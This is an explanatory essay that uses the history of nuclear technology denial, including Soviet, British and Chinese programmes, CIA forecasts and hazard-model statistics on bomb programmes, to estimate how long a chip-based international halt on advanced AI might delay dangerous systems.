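# How long technology denial delayed nuclear weapons and other technologies, and what this implies for a halt on AI

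## What a proliferation lag is, and what an AI halt would need it to show

Technology denial is the effort by states that have a dangerous technology to keep other states and groups from getting it. Since 1945 governments have used secrecy, export licences, treaties, inspections and sometimes air strikes to do this. A standing set of such controls is called a technology-denial regime. Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. Carl Robichaud points out in the magazine *Asterisk* that the atomic bomb arrived in the same decade as jet engines, radar, microwave ovens and electronic computers. Almost all the other inventions of that era spread around the world, but only nine countries have the bomb today.

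That contrast interests people who want an AI halt, an international agreement that stops the development of more capable artificial intelligence for a period. Such an agreement would depend on preventing anyone from holding large numbers of specialised computer chips without supervision, much as nuclear controls depend on guarding weapon-usable material. No such agreement has been in force, so there is no direct evidence of how many years one could last. The indirect evidence is how long earlier controls delayed the spread of other technologies.

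### How states control the bomb

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, whose nuclei split when slow neutrons strike them. Each split releases more neutrons, so the reaction can sustain itself. The most important fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which has almost the same chemical and physical properties, so enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, is difficult and expensive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes enrichment as the main barrier to a uranium bomb. Ordinary power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is typically enriched to 90 per cent or more. Operators can reconfigure a plant that makes reactor-grade uranium so that it makes weapons-grade uranium.

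Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. A reactor produces it by irradiating uranium, and a reprocessing plant extracts it from the spent fuel. Separating two elements is easier than separating two isotopes of one element, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling.

Knowledge of how to design a nuclear weapon spreads more easily than the plants that make the material for one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) cites historical research finding that access to information about weapon design was often not enough to produce a weapon. Governments that want to hinder a bomb programme therefore monitor the material and the machinery that makes it. They also track breakout time, which in the nuclear case is the minimum time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

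Three institutions do most of this work. One is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States (first test in 1945), the Soviet Union (1949), the United Kingdom (1952), France (1960) and China (1964) (US Department of Energy, *The Safeguards System of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2021). These five promise not to pass nuclear weapons on, and all other parties promise not to acquire them. The treaty has 191 parties and is under strain. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reported that the conference deadlocked over Iran in May. By October, with the United States at war with Iran, Tehran faced a decision over whether to remain a party, according to Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch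 the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep these promises. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* defines safeguards as technical measures for verifying that a state has not misused its facilities or diverted material from peaceful uses. A basic safeguards agreement covers the sites and materials that a state declares. After inspectors found a covert weapons programme in Iraq in the 1990s, the agency added a stricter protocol that gives them wider access, and 140 states have accepted it.

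The Nuclear Suppliers Group consists of 48 governments that apply common, voluntary guidelines to their nuclear exports. Each government decides on its own licences. The group grew out of meetings that followed India's 1974 nuclear test. The group says it extended its lists to dual-use goods in 1992 because one NPT party had bought uncontrolled industrial items and used them to build controlled ones.

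### The draft agreement on AI

In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until someone can do so safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would hold a veto.

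The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | up to 10^22 FLOP | no report or approval |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, listed methods only |
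| Training a new model | above 10^24 FLOP | ban |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | above 10^23 FLOP | ban |
| Holding chips together or networked | above 16 H100e | only in declared, monitored sites |

The ban would apply to training runs well below the frontier of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had passed 10^24 FLOP. Companies could keep running these models, since the draft restricts training, not ordinary use.

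The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the low numerical precision that suits AI training. Sixteen of them, working at half their peak rate, perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that speed a run of 10^22 FLOP takes a week and a run of 10^24 takes two years. The largest unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the prohibited range only slowly, and to train faster, a covert project would have to gather more chips and risk discovery. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover few private individuals.

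Parties would have 120 days to move every larger cluster into declared sites, a step called chip consolidation. Scher and colleagues expect this to be easy for data centres with 100,000 chips and probably for those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think clusters with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The model for these measures is the IAEA, which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities.

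Controlling chips alone would not work for long. Better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, so the clusters that inspectors must find would shrink at the same rate. The draft therefore also restricts research. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists the restricted fields, including more efficient AI chips, training spread over many sites, and methods that would sharply reduce the computation a general-purpose system needs. The draft permits sanctions against violators and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks.

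Chips are the AI counterpart of fissile material because the other ingredients of AI are easy to copy, and nobody can take back an algorithm once it is published. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that set chips apart. Large clusters are detectable, since they fill big buildings and draw dozens of megawatts. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, very few firms make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. By comparison, each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, therefore propose treating advanced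 AI chips the way governments treat enriched uranium.

Sastry and colleagues themselves correct the comparison between AI chips and uranium. An enrichment plant processes uranium, whereas a chip does the processing. An AI chip therefore corresponds to a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre corresponds to the enrichment plant. On that reading, the history of centrifuge controls is closer to the AI case than the history of guarding uranium.

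Scher and colleagues cite nuclear or other precedents for most articles of their draft agreement. They caution that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to a measure and carry it out, not that the measure will achieve its purpose. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short, and they want an agreement that could last for decades.

### Lag, duration and delay

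Writers on proliferation use "how long it took" for three different quantities.

- The proliferation lag is the number of years between the first holder's success and a later holder's success.
- The programme duration is the number of years between a country's decision to build and its first working device.
- The counterfactual delay is the number of extra years that the regime caused: *time observed under the regime − time expected without it*.

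A country's lag can be much longer or much shorter than its programme. China tested its first bomb nineteen years after the United States did, but the People's Republic was not founded until 1949, so its programme was at least four years shorter than its lag. The Soviet Union began work during the war, and its programme lasted longer than its lag.

The United States exploded its first nuclear device in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, a lag of a little over four years. It is harder to establish how much of that lag American secrecy caused, because that depends on when Soviet physicists would have succeeded if the Americans had kept no secrets. Several estimates are defensible. If mining uranium and building reactors was the slow part, American blueprints would have saved the Soviets only months. But the blueprints might have spared them enough false starts to test in 1947, in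 which case secrecy delayed them by two years. Soviet spies also obtained some of the secrets, so the four-year lag occurred under leaky secrecy, and tighter secrecy might have lengthened it.

Forecasts made at the time do not settle the question. A 1949 US intelligence report, which Robichaud cites, put the most likely date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at 1950. The Soviets tested one only months after the report. Analysts with access to secret information were therefore wrong by almost four years about what would happen under the actual controls. An estimate of what would have happened under different controls is unlikely to be more accurate, and an error of four years is as large as the entire Soviet lag. Researchers cannot observe the counterfactual date, but they can narrow the range by comparing programmes that faced strict controls with similar ones that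 did not, or by estimating from the engineering how long the work should take.

The delay can even be negative. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that denying a country chips encourages it to smuggle them, find methods that need less computation and build its own supply chain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that domestic chip production in more countries would remove the present opportunity for control. If a regime prompts a country to start a chip industry years earlier than it otherwise would have, part of the time gained at first is lost later.

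An AI halt should be judged by its counterfactual delay, which is the date of the first dangerous system under the agreement minus the date without it. The proliferation lag fits less well because it is measured from the first success, and the agreement is meant to prevent any success at all. The NPT has survived India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea becoming nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence, built anywhere, as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so on their view a halt fails once the fastest violator succeeds, however long the average violator would take. If ten covert projects each had an independent one-in-ten chance of success within a decade, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

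### Forecasting from a reference class

A forecaster can estimate a future delay from past ones by using a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to serve as a guide. The forecaster first chooses the class, then finds the base rate, which is how often or how fast the outcome occurred in those cases, and then adjusts for what is unusual about the present case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this order in the 1970s because people who plan a project from its details tend to underestimate how long it will take. Such planners think through the steps they know about but leave out the troubles they cannot foresee, which are already included in the durations of finished projects.

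The method does better than reasoning from details when there are many past cases, when the records include failures as well as successes, and when the forces at work have stayed much the same. Failures are a particular problem with weapons programmes because some governments gave up and others are still trying, so nobody has observed how long they would have needed. Statisticians call these censored cases. A forecaster who averages only the successes will make the bomb look quicker to build than it is.

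A base rate drawn from few cases can also mislead badly. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that "so far no country has resisted the temptation" to build atomic weapons once it was physically able to. Robichaud counts three nuclear powers at the time, so Healey was extrapolating from a base rate of three out of three. Forecasts based on technical capacity did little better. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, gave President Kennedy a secret study naming eight states that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had it by then. India tested a device in 1974, South Africa later built six warheads and dismantled them, and the other four never built any.

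How well one expects denial to work also depends on which reference class one picks. Almost all the major inventions of the 1940s spread, so a forecaster who compares AI with them will expect denial to fail. But most countries with the technical means to build a bomb do not have one. Robichaud counts about two dozen that keep some capacity in reserve and nine that are armed. He explains that the great majority weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb, helped by security guarantees from allies and a growing norm against nuclear weapons. Their restraint is therefore little evidence of how long export controls could delay a government that had decided to build one. Robichaud thinks that even countries of modest means, such as Pakistan and North Korea, could succeed with time and luck if they were determined to build.

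Academic work on the nuclear analogy has mostly avoided this difficulty, because researchers have seldom needed to put a number on the delay. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that they use the comparison to supply concepts, warn against past mistakes and make it possible to discuss bold proposals, and she argues that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. She also passes on two warnings from the studies: history doesn't directly show what would have happened otherwise, and nuclear weapons are a single case. Both warnings matter more for anyone using nuclear history to estimate an AI delay in years, because the estimate holds only if the two technologies are alike in whatever caused the delay. AI differs from the bomb in ways that affect this. For example,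 a thief who copies a trained model can skip the training run. If governments come to want advanced AI as much as Pakistan wanted the bomb, the relevant cases are the states that seriously tried to build nuclear weapons.

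## How long each country took to build the bomb

Ten states have built nuclear weapons: the nine that have them today and South Africa, which dismantled its own. The table gives the year each government decided to build, the year of its first test or usable device, and its lag behind the United States.

| State | Decision to build | First test or device | Years after the US | Main outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
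| United States | 1941–42 | 1945 | 0 | British research and scientists |
| Soviet Union | 1942 (research), 1945 (crash programme) | 1949 | 4 | spies in the US and British projects; German specialists and uranium |
| United Kingdom | 1941, again in 1947 | 1952 | 7 | wartime share in the US project |
| France | 1954–58 | 1960 | 15 | little |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 19 | Soviet plants and advisers until 1960 |
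| Israel | 1955–58 | 1967 (device) | 22 | French reactor |
| India | disputed, mid-1950s to 1972 | 1974 | 29 | Canadian reactor, US heavy water |
| South Africa | 1973–78 | 1979 (device) | 34 | US research reactor and training |
| Pakistan | 1972 | mid-1980s (device), 1998 (test) | about 40 (device), 53 (test) | stolen European centrifuge designs, Chinese help |
| North Korea | about 1980, uncertain | 2006 | 61 | Soviet research reactor and training |

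The test dates are well established. Israel and South Africa have never acknowledged a test, so the table uses the year each probably had its first device. Pakistan probably had a device more than ten years before it tested one.

Decision dates are much less certain, because some governments paid for research long before they committed themselves to a bomb. India is the extreme case. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that by 1966 India had been running a covert bomb programme for over a decade, which would mean it took nearly twenty years to build a bomb. But Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved building a device only in 1972, and India took two years from then.

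The later lags are long largely because the programmes began late. Pakistan tested 53 years after the United States, but according to *Nuclear Engineering International*, it did not decide to develop nuclear weapons until about 1972, 27 years after the first US test. The Soviet, British and Chinese programmes are better evidence of what controls can do, because in each case another country withheld help from a government that had already decided to build the bomb.

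### The Soviet Union

Secrecy came too late to keep the basic idea from Soviet physicists. *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), given by the historian who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, describes how they reached it. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England, had openly published a method for calculating how much uranium an explosive chain reaction needs. He and a colleague then used it to secretly persuade the British government that a bomb would take kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. Two physicists in Leningrad read Peierls's published paper and came to a similar conclusion in 1941.

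A secret British report of July 1941 concluded that a bomb was feasible within a few years, and a Soviet agent had delivered it to Moscow by October. The Soviet government did nothing with it. German armies were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it early in 1943. The project employed only about twenty physicists during the war, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014). The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising Holloway's book, reports that Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the American project by 1945 and still felt no urgency.

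The bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to make the bomb the state's first priority two weeks later, on 20 August 1945. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied it because they were under pressure to be quick.

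The United States tried to withhold uranium as well as designs. An Anglo-American trust bought up foreign ore, and US troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that the Soviets were about to occupy. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. But a Soviet search party had found another 100 tons of oxide in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The reactor started up in December 1946. That year prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany, and the shortage eased.

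The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, two years later than Kurchatov had originally promised. Plutonium production ran into trouble, and the first production reactor did not work properly until the autumn of 1948.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb nearly four years earlier than Washington had forecast. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces how American analysts arrived at their forecast of mid-1953. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next two years they moved towards mid-1953, and they repeated that forecast five days before the test. Their main reason was the Soviet Union's poor uranium supply. The United States had a near-monopoly of ore containing 50 per cent uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2 per cent. The analysts also assumed that export controls on equipment were working.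 British analysts, who also based their forecast on uranium, expected a bomb in January 1951.

The analysts had evidence against this. A source in an East German chemical works reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is useful for making uranium metal. Total US production was then 3 to 5 tons a year. The shipments implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts believed that the Soviets did not have enough ore for this and discounted the report. Because they were confident in the denial of uranium, they misread a sign that it was failing. During an AI halt, officials could make the same error if they estimated a rival's progress from the number of chips they believed it had.

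The museum's history estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union six months to two years, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. The first bomb of native Soviet design provides a rough check. According to *Physics Today* (1996), it exploded on 24 September 1951, 25 months after the copy of the American bomb. That gap may overstate the time saved, because Soviet designers might have finished their own bomb sooner if they had not been busy with the American one, or understate it, because they also learned from building the copy.

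The German contribution is more controversial. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov 2000), as quoted in *The Moscow Times* (2019), concluded that the Soviets did not need German help but that it "certainly accelerated" their work. *Nuclear Engineering International* cites unnamed analysts who estimated that it sped up the Soviet work by five to ten years. That is hard to believe of the first bomb, which used plutonium. Much of the Germans' work was on enriching uranium, and the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

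If the spies saved six months to two years, perfect secrecy would have lengthened the Soviet lag from four years to between four and a half and six years. The Soviet Union would still have had the bomb well before mid-1953. Secrecy also could not have hidden the most useful fact, that a bomb would work, because Hiroshima had made it public.

### Britain after 1946

Britain knew far more about the American bomb than a foreign government could normally learn, but its post-war programme still took longer than the Soviet crash programme. Churchill's government decided to build a bomb in 1941, and in 1943 it merged its work into the American project. British scientists went to Los Alamos but had little access to Hanford, where the Americans produced plutonium.

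In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred sharing nuclear weapon information with other countries, including allies. In January 1947 a small group of ministers under Clement Attlee decided that Britain would build its own bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. Engineers built two reactors and a separation plant at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England. The first reactor started in October 1950, and the plant produced its first plutonium metal in the spring of 1952. Britain tested a bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952, five years and nine months after the decision.

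Britain tested its bomb only about six months after producing its first plutonium, which suggests that building the factories, rather than designing the bomb, determined how long the project took. More design information from Los Alamos would therefore have saved little time, but a supply of plutonium or the drawings of the Hanford plutonium plant might have saved a good deal. The United States tested a bomb less than four years after President Roosevelt approved the project in October 1941. If American help had let Britain match that pace, the British bomb would have come about two years earlier. This is only a rough guide, because post-war Britain was short of money and materials and could not have spent as heavily as the United States did during the war.

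The embargo also did not last. In 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb without American help, the United States resumed cooperation.

### China after the Soviet withdrawal

China received a great deal of Soviet help and then lost it. Its leaders decided to build a bomb in January 1955, and in 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to supply plants, training and a sample bomb. In June 1959 the Soviet Union refused to hand over the bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it recalled its advisers. Chinese engineers finished the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which the Soviets had helped to equip, and China exploded a uranium device on 16 October 1964. The programme took nearly ten years, including a little over five after the Soviet refusal.

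American analysts were slow to notice the break. In September 1960 they still thought Soviet weapons aid to China was possible, although naval intelligence dissented, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005). By June 1963 they had a good estimate of when China would first test a bomb. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) gave early 1964 as the earliest date and late 1964 or beyond as more likely. But the CIA based these dates on the plutonium it thought a small reactor could produce, and did not know that China would soon have weapons-grade uranium.

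It is impossible to say precisely how long the withdrawal delayed China. The CIA's analysts blamed "serious difficulties" on both the Soviet cutoff and China's domestic economic problems. The famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation, happened in the same years. The delay almost certainly did not exceed the five years between the refusal and the test, and it was probably much shorter, since China would have needed some of that time even with Soviet advisers.

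Soviet policy as a whole probably brought the Chinese bomb forward. The plant at Lanzhou remained useful after the advisers left. Controls that begin after years of trade generally have this weakness, because a country can keep using what it has already received. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if a country kept any chips out of the monitored sites when it began.

### The Nth Country Experiment

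By the 1960s the American government wanted to know how much protection secrecy about weapon design still gave. In the spring of 1964 Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. Officials called the exercise the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified records, but the government has removed almost everything about the design from them.

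The physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had to produce a credible design for a weapon that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations". They could use unclassified literature and the laboratory's computers, but not classified information. A committee of weapons experts followed their progress but communicated with them only in writing, because the experts' facial expressions might have revealed that the physicists were on the right track. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

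The laboratory had expected the work to take one year, but it took nearly three and required about three person-years of effort. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966 and held a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They learned the result only after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran designer, told them that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

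One appendix to the report estimated that the plants to produce the imaginary country's plutonium would cost $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred.

The experiment does not show that any three physicists could have done it. Asked about this at a briefing, Frank suggested that they could not, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. No one built the device, and Frank doubted that stolen blueprints would convey all the skill that a weapons laboratory gains through practice. The participants listed two advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos: they knew that a bomb was possible, and they had twenty years of published physics to read.

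Secrecy about design was therefore less useful in 1964 than in 1945. A few able people could work out a design in about three years, and if they did so while others built the reactor, secrecy might not delay the bomb at all. Secrecy about AI methods would probably become less useful in the same way as public research caught up, but a halt that relied on controlling chips would depend less on secrecy.

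### The forecasts of 1963

A month after McNamara gave President Kennedy his list of eight possible nuclear states, Kennedy publicly warned that there could be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. In June 1963 the CIA also counted eight capable states, but with Canada and Italy in place of Australia and South Africa. It estimated how long each would need to go from deciding to build a bomb to having a first device.

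| State | CIA estimate, June 1963 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years after decision | no bomb |
| Israel | 2–3 years after decision | device in 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 years after decision | weapons research, no bomb |
| West Germany | 4–5 years after decision | no bomb |
| India | 4–5 years after decision | test in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 years after decision | no bomb |
| Japan | 5–6 years after decision | no bomb |
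| China | possibly as early as 1964 | test in October 1964 |

The CIA estimated how long each country would take to build a bomb if it decided to, so the five that never decided to build one do not show that the forecast was wrong. Its analysts wrote that, apart from China and Israel, "only time and self-imposed restraints" stood between the countries in the forecast and some kind of nuclear capability. They did not expect widespread proliferation within ten years, and they were right.

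The estimate for India also includes a rare attempt to quantify the effect of controls. India had a Canadian-designed reactor that could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year, but it used American heavy water, which came with inspections. The analysts thought India could switch to its own heavy water and escape the controls in about two years, then build a device in two or three more. By their estimate, the safeguards would delay a country that set out to evade them by about two years. India did not decide to evade them at the time, so the estimate was not tested.

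Analysts found intentions harder to judge than capabilities. In 1964 they concluded that Israel had probably not yet decided to build a bomb, which Burr (2012) describes as a mistake. In 1966 they judged that India was the only country likely to start a weapons programme in the next several years. A year after India's test, the CIA listed ten potential nuclear powers, according to *Asterisk*, and since then only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built a bomb.

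### Programmes that governments dropped

Several governments went further than Canada or Italy and then stopped. Only those that denial stopped are evidence of how well controls work.

Sweden ran covert nuclear weapons research in the 1950s and 1960s, and its armed forces wanted the bomb, but the country lost interest. The CIA noted in 1963 that the Swedish government had repeatedly announced that a decision was imminent, then postponed it. Sweden had good reactors and scientists but still needed a plant to separate plutonium, and analysts had no firm evidence that it had started one. Public opinion turned against the bomb, and Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, counts Sweden's programme among those that never got past exploration because of a lack of motivation.

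The cases of Argentina and Brazil are less clear. Both stayed outside the treaty for decades, and Brazil considered it an affront to its sovereignty, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). When foreign suppliers tightened their terms in the 1970s, both countries secretly developed uranium enrichment, which Argentina announced in 1983 and Brazil in 1987. Supplier controls therefore slowed the two programmes but did not stop them, and may have pushed both countries towards plants that no foreigner inspected. The programmes lost their military purpose after civilian governments replaced the generals and the two countries agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Historians still disagree about whether Argentina ever meant to build a bomb. Montgomery attributes both outcomes largely to weak motives.

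Denial did stop South Korea. President Park Chung-hee began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops, and arranged to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. The United States pressed both governments and made clear to South Korea that the alliance was at stake. South Korea gave up the French plant in 1976 because Park, who still wanted a bomb, needed American protection more.

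Taiwan began work on a bomb after China's 1964 nuclear test and bought a research reactor from Canada of the same general type as India's. In the 1970s the United States forced it to stop separating plutonium. Taiwan later resumed the work in secret, and in January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at its nuclear institute, defected to the United States with evidence of it. The United States then made Taiwan shut the reactor down. Denial kept Taiwan from building a bomb for more than twenty years, even though it tried twice, but this required an informant inside the programme and pressure from the United States, on which Taiwan depended for its defence. Neither the United States nor China, the two states that would lead the proposed AI agreement, depends on another country for its defence in this way.

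## Statistical studies of success, failure and duration in bomb programmes

Political scientists have compiled lists of all known bomb programmes and looked for patterns in them to learn how often programmes fail and how long a typical one takes, which the national histories do not show. The lists are short, because by the usual count only seventeen governments have made a dedicated effort to build a nuclear weapon.

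### How researchers code a programme

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, compiled a dataset that many later studies use. They sorted countries into four categories, which PNNL, a US government laboratory, lists as not interested, exploring, pursuing and acquiring. A government is exploring when it studies the option of a bomb or builds capacity it might use later. It is pursuing once its leaders decide on a dedicated effort to build one. Acquisition usually means the first nuclear test or, for a state that does not test, the first usable weapon.

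The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), used these codings, with some changes, to measure how long each pursuit lasted.

| State | Start | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | success |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | success |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | 6 | success |
| France | 1954 | 6 | success |
| China | 1955 | 9 | success |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | success |
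| India | 1964 | 10 | success |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | success |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | success |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | success |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 | still running when Hymans wrote |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | abandoned |

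Several entries depend on judgement. Singh and Way coded Argentina as pursuing the bomb from 1978 to 1990, but Hymans left it out because he had studied the case in detail and concluded that Argentina never had a weapons project. He added Yugoslavia because its leader, Tito, ordered a bomb in 1974, although little came of it. He dated North Korea's success to 2009 because he considered its 2006 test a failure. The list omits Taiwan, one of the clearest cases of successful denial.

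All seven programmes that began before 1970 succeeded, as did three of the ten that began in 1970 or later. Hymans reports that the successful programmes took about seven years on average in the early group and about seventeen in the later one, though the durations in his chart average 7.6 and 17.3 years. Israel probably had a device by 1967, nine years after its programme began, and using that date lowers the early average to 6.7 years. The later average is based on only three programmes, which took 5, 18 and 29 years.

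### From durations to a yearly hazard

Hymans's averages leave out the censored cases (the six abandoned programmes and Iran's unfinished one). A programme that ran for 33 years without producing a bomb is still evidence that bombs can take a long time.

Hazard models use that information. The hazard is the chance that a programme succeeds in a given year, provided it has not succeeded already. The simplest estimate divides the number of successes by the total number of years that all the programmes ran:

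*hazard = successes ÷ total programme-years*

A failed programme adds years to the total but no success, so it lowers the estimated hazard. If the hazard is constant at *h*, the share of programmes still without a bomb after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). That share falls to one half at *t* = ln 2 ÷ *h*, the median time to success.

In Hymans's data, the ten successful programmes ran for 105 years in total, the six abandoned ones for 81 and Iran's for 26, which makes 212 programme-years. Ten successes in 212 years give a hazard of 0.047, or 4.7 per cent a year, and a median time to success of 0.693 ÷ 0.047, or about 15 years. Leaving out the censored cases (the abandoned programmes and Iran's) raises the hazard to 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5 per cent a year, and roughly halves the median, to about 7 years.

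| Programmes | Successes | Programme-years | Hazard per year | Median time to success | Median from successes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seventeen | 10 | 212 | 4.7% | 15 years | 7 years |
| Started before 1970 | 7 | 53 | 13.2% | 5 years | 5 years |
| Started in 1970 or later | 3 | 159 | 1.9% | 37 years | 12 years |

The slowdown is much larger on this measure than in Hymans's averages. The average duration of successful programmes a little more than doubled, but the hazard fell to a seventh of its earlier level. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall. The early programmes account for a quarter of programme-years but seven of the ten successes. If the hazard had been constant, the probability of seven or more successes falling in that quarter would be about 1 in 300.

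The figure of 37 years is much less certain. With only three successes, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 180 years. The assumption of a constant hazard is also not strictly true, since no country has built a bomb in less than three years. The Kaplan–Meier method avoids that assumption by recalculating the share of programmes still without a bomb each time one succeeds, counting only those still running. It gives a median time to a bomb of 15 years for all seventeen programmes and 29 years for the later ten.

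The results also depend on which programmes are included and when each is taken to have started. *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) lists five problems with statistical work on proliferation, the first being that start and end dates are ambiguous and researchers seldom check whether other dates would change their results. Restoring Argentina and removing Yugoslavia changes the later group's total by only one year. Moving India's start date from 1964 to 1972 matters more, because India then becomes a two-year success in the later group and lowers that group's median from 37 years to 28.

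Both methods also assume that the abandoned programmes would have had the same chance of success as the others if they had continued. The true median is longer if governments gave up because their programmes were hopeless, and shorter if foreign pressure stopped programmes that were going well. The median also describes how long programmes would take if none were abandoned. Six of the later programmes were abandoned and three produced a bomb, so in any given year a programme was twice as likely to end without a bomb as with one.

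### What predicts pursuit and success

Larger studies ask which characteristics of a country make a bomb more likely. Many use the Cox proportional-hazards model, in which a country's hazard is a baseline multiplied by a factor for each characteristic:

*h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)*

Here *h₀(t)* is the baseline hazard after *t* years, *x* is a characteristic such as having received foreign help, and *β* is the strength of its effect. If *x* is 1 for countries with help and 0 for the rest, then e^β is the hazard with help divided by the hazard without it. The baseline hazard can rise or fall over time.

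Singh and Way found that proliferation was strongly associated with economic development, external threats, weak ties to the world economy and the lack of a security guarantee from a great power. In another influential study, published in 2007, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that countries with more of the industry and expertise needed for a bomb were more likely to start a weapons programme. They also concluded that the spread of nuclear knowledge had outweighed the restraining effect of the NPT.

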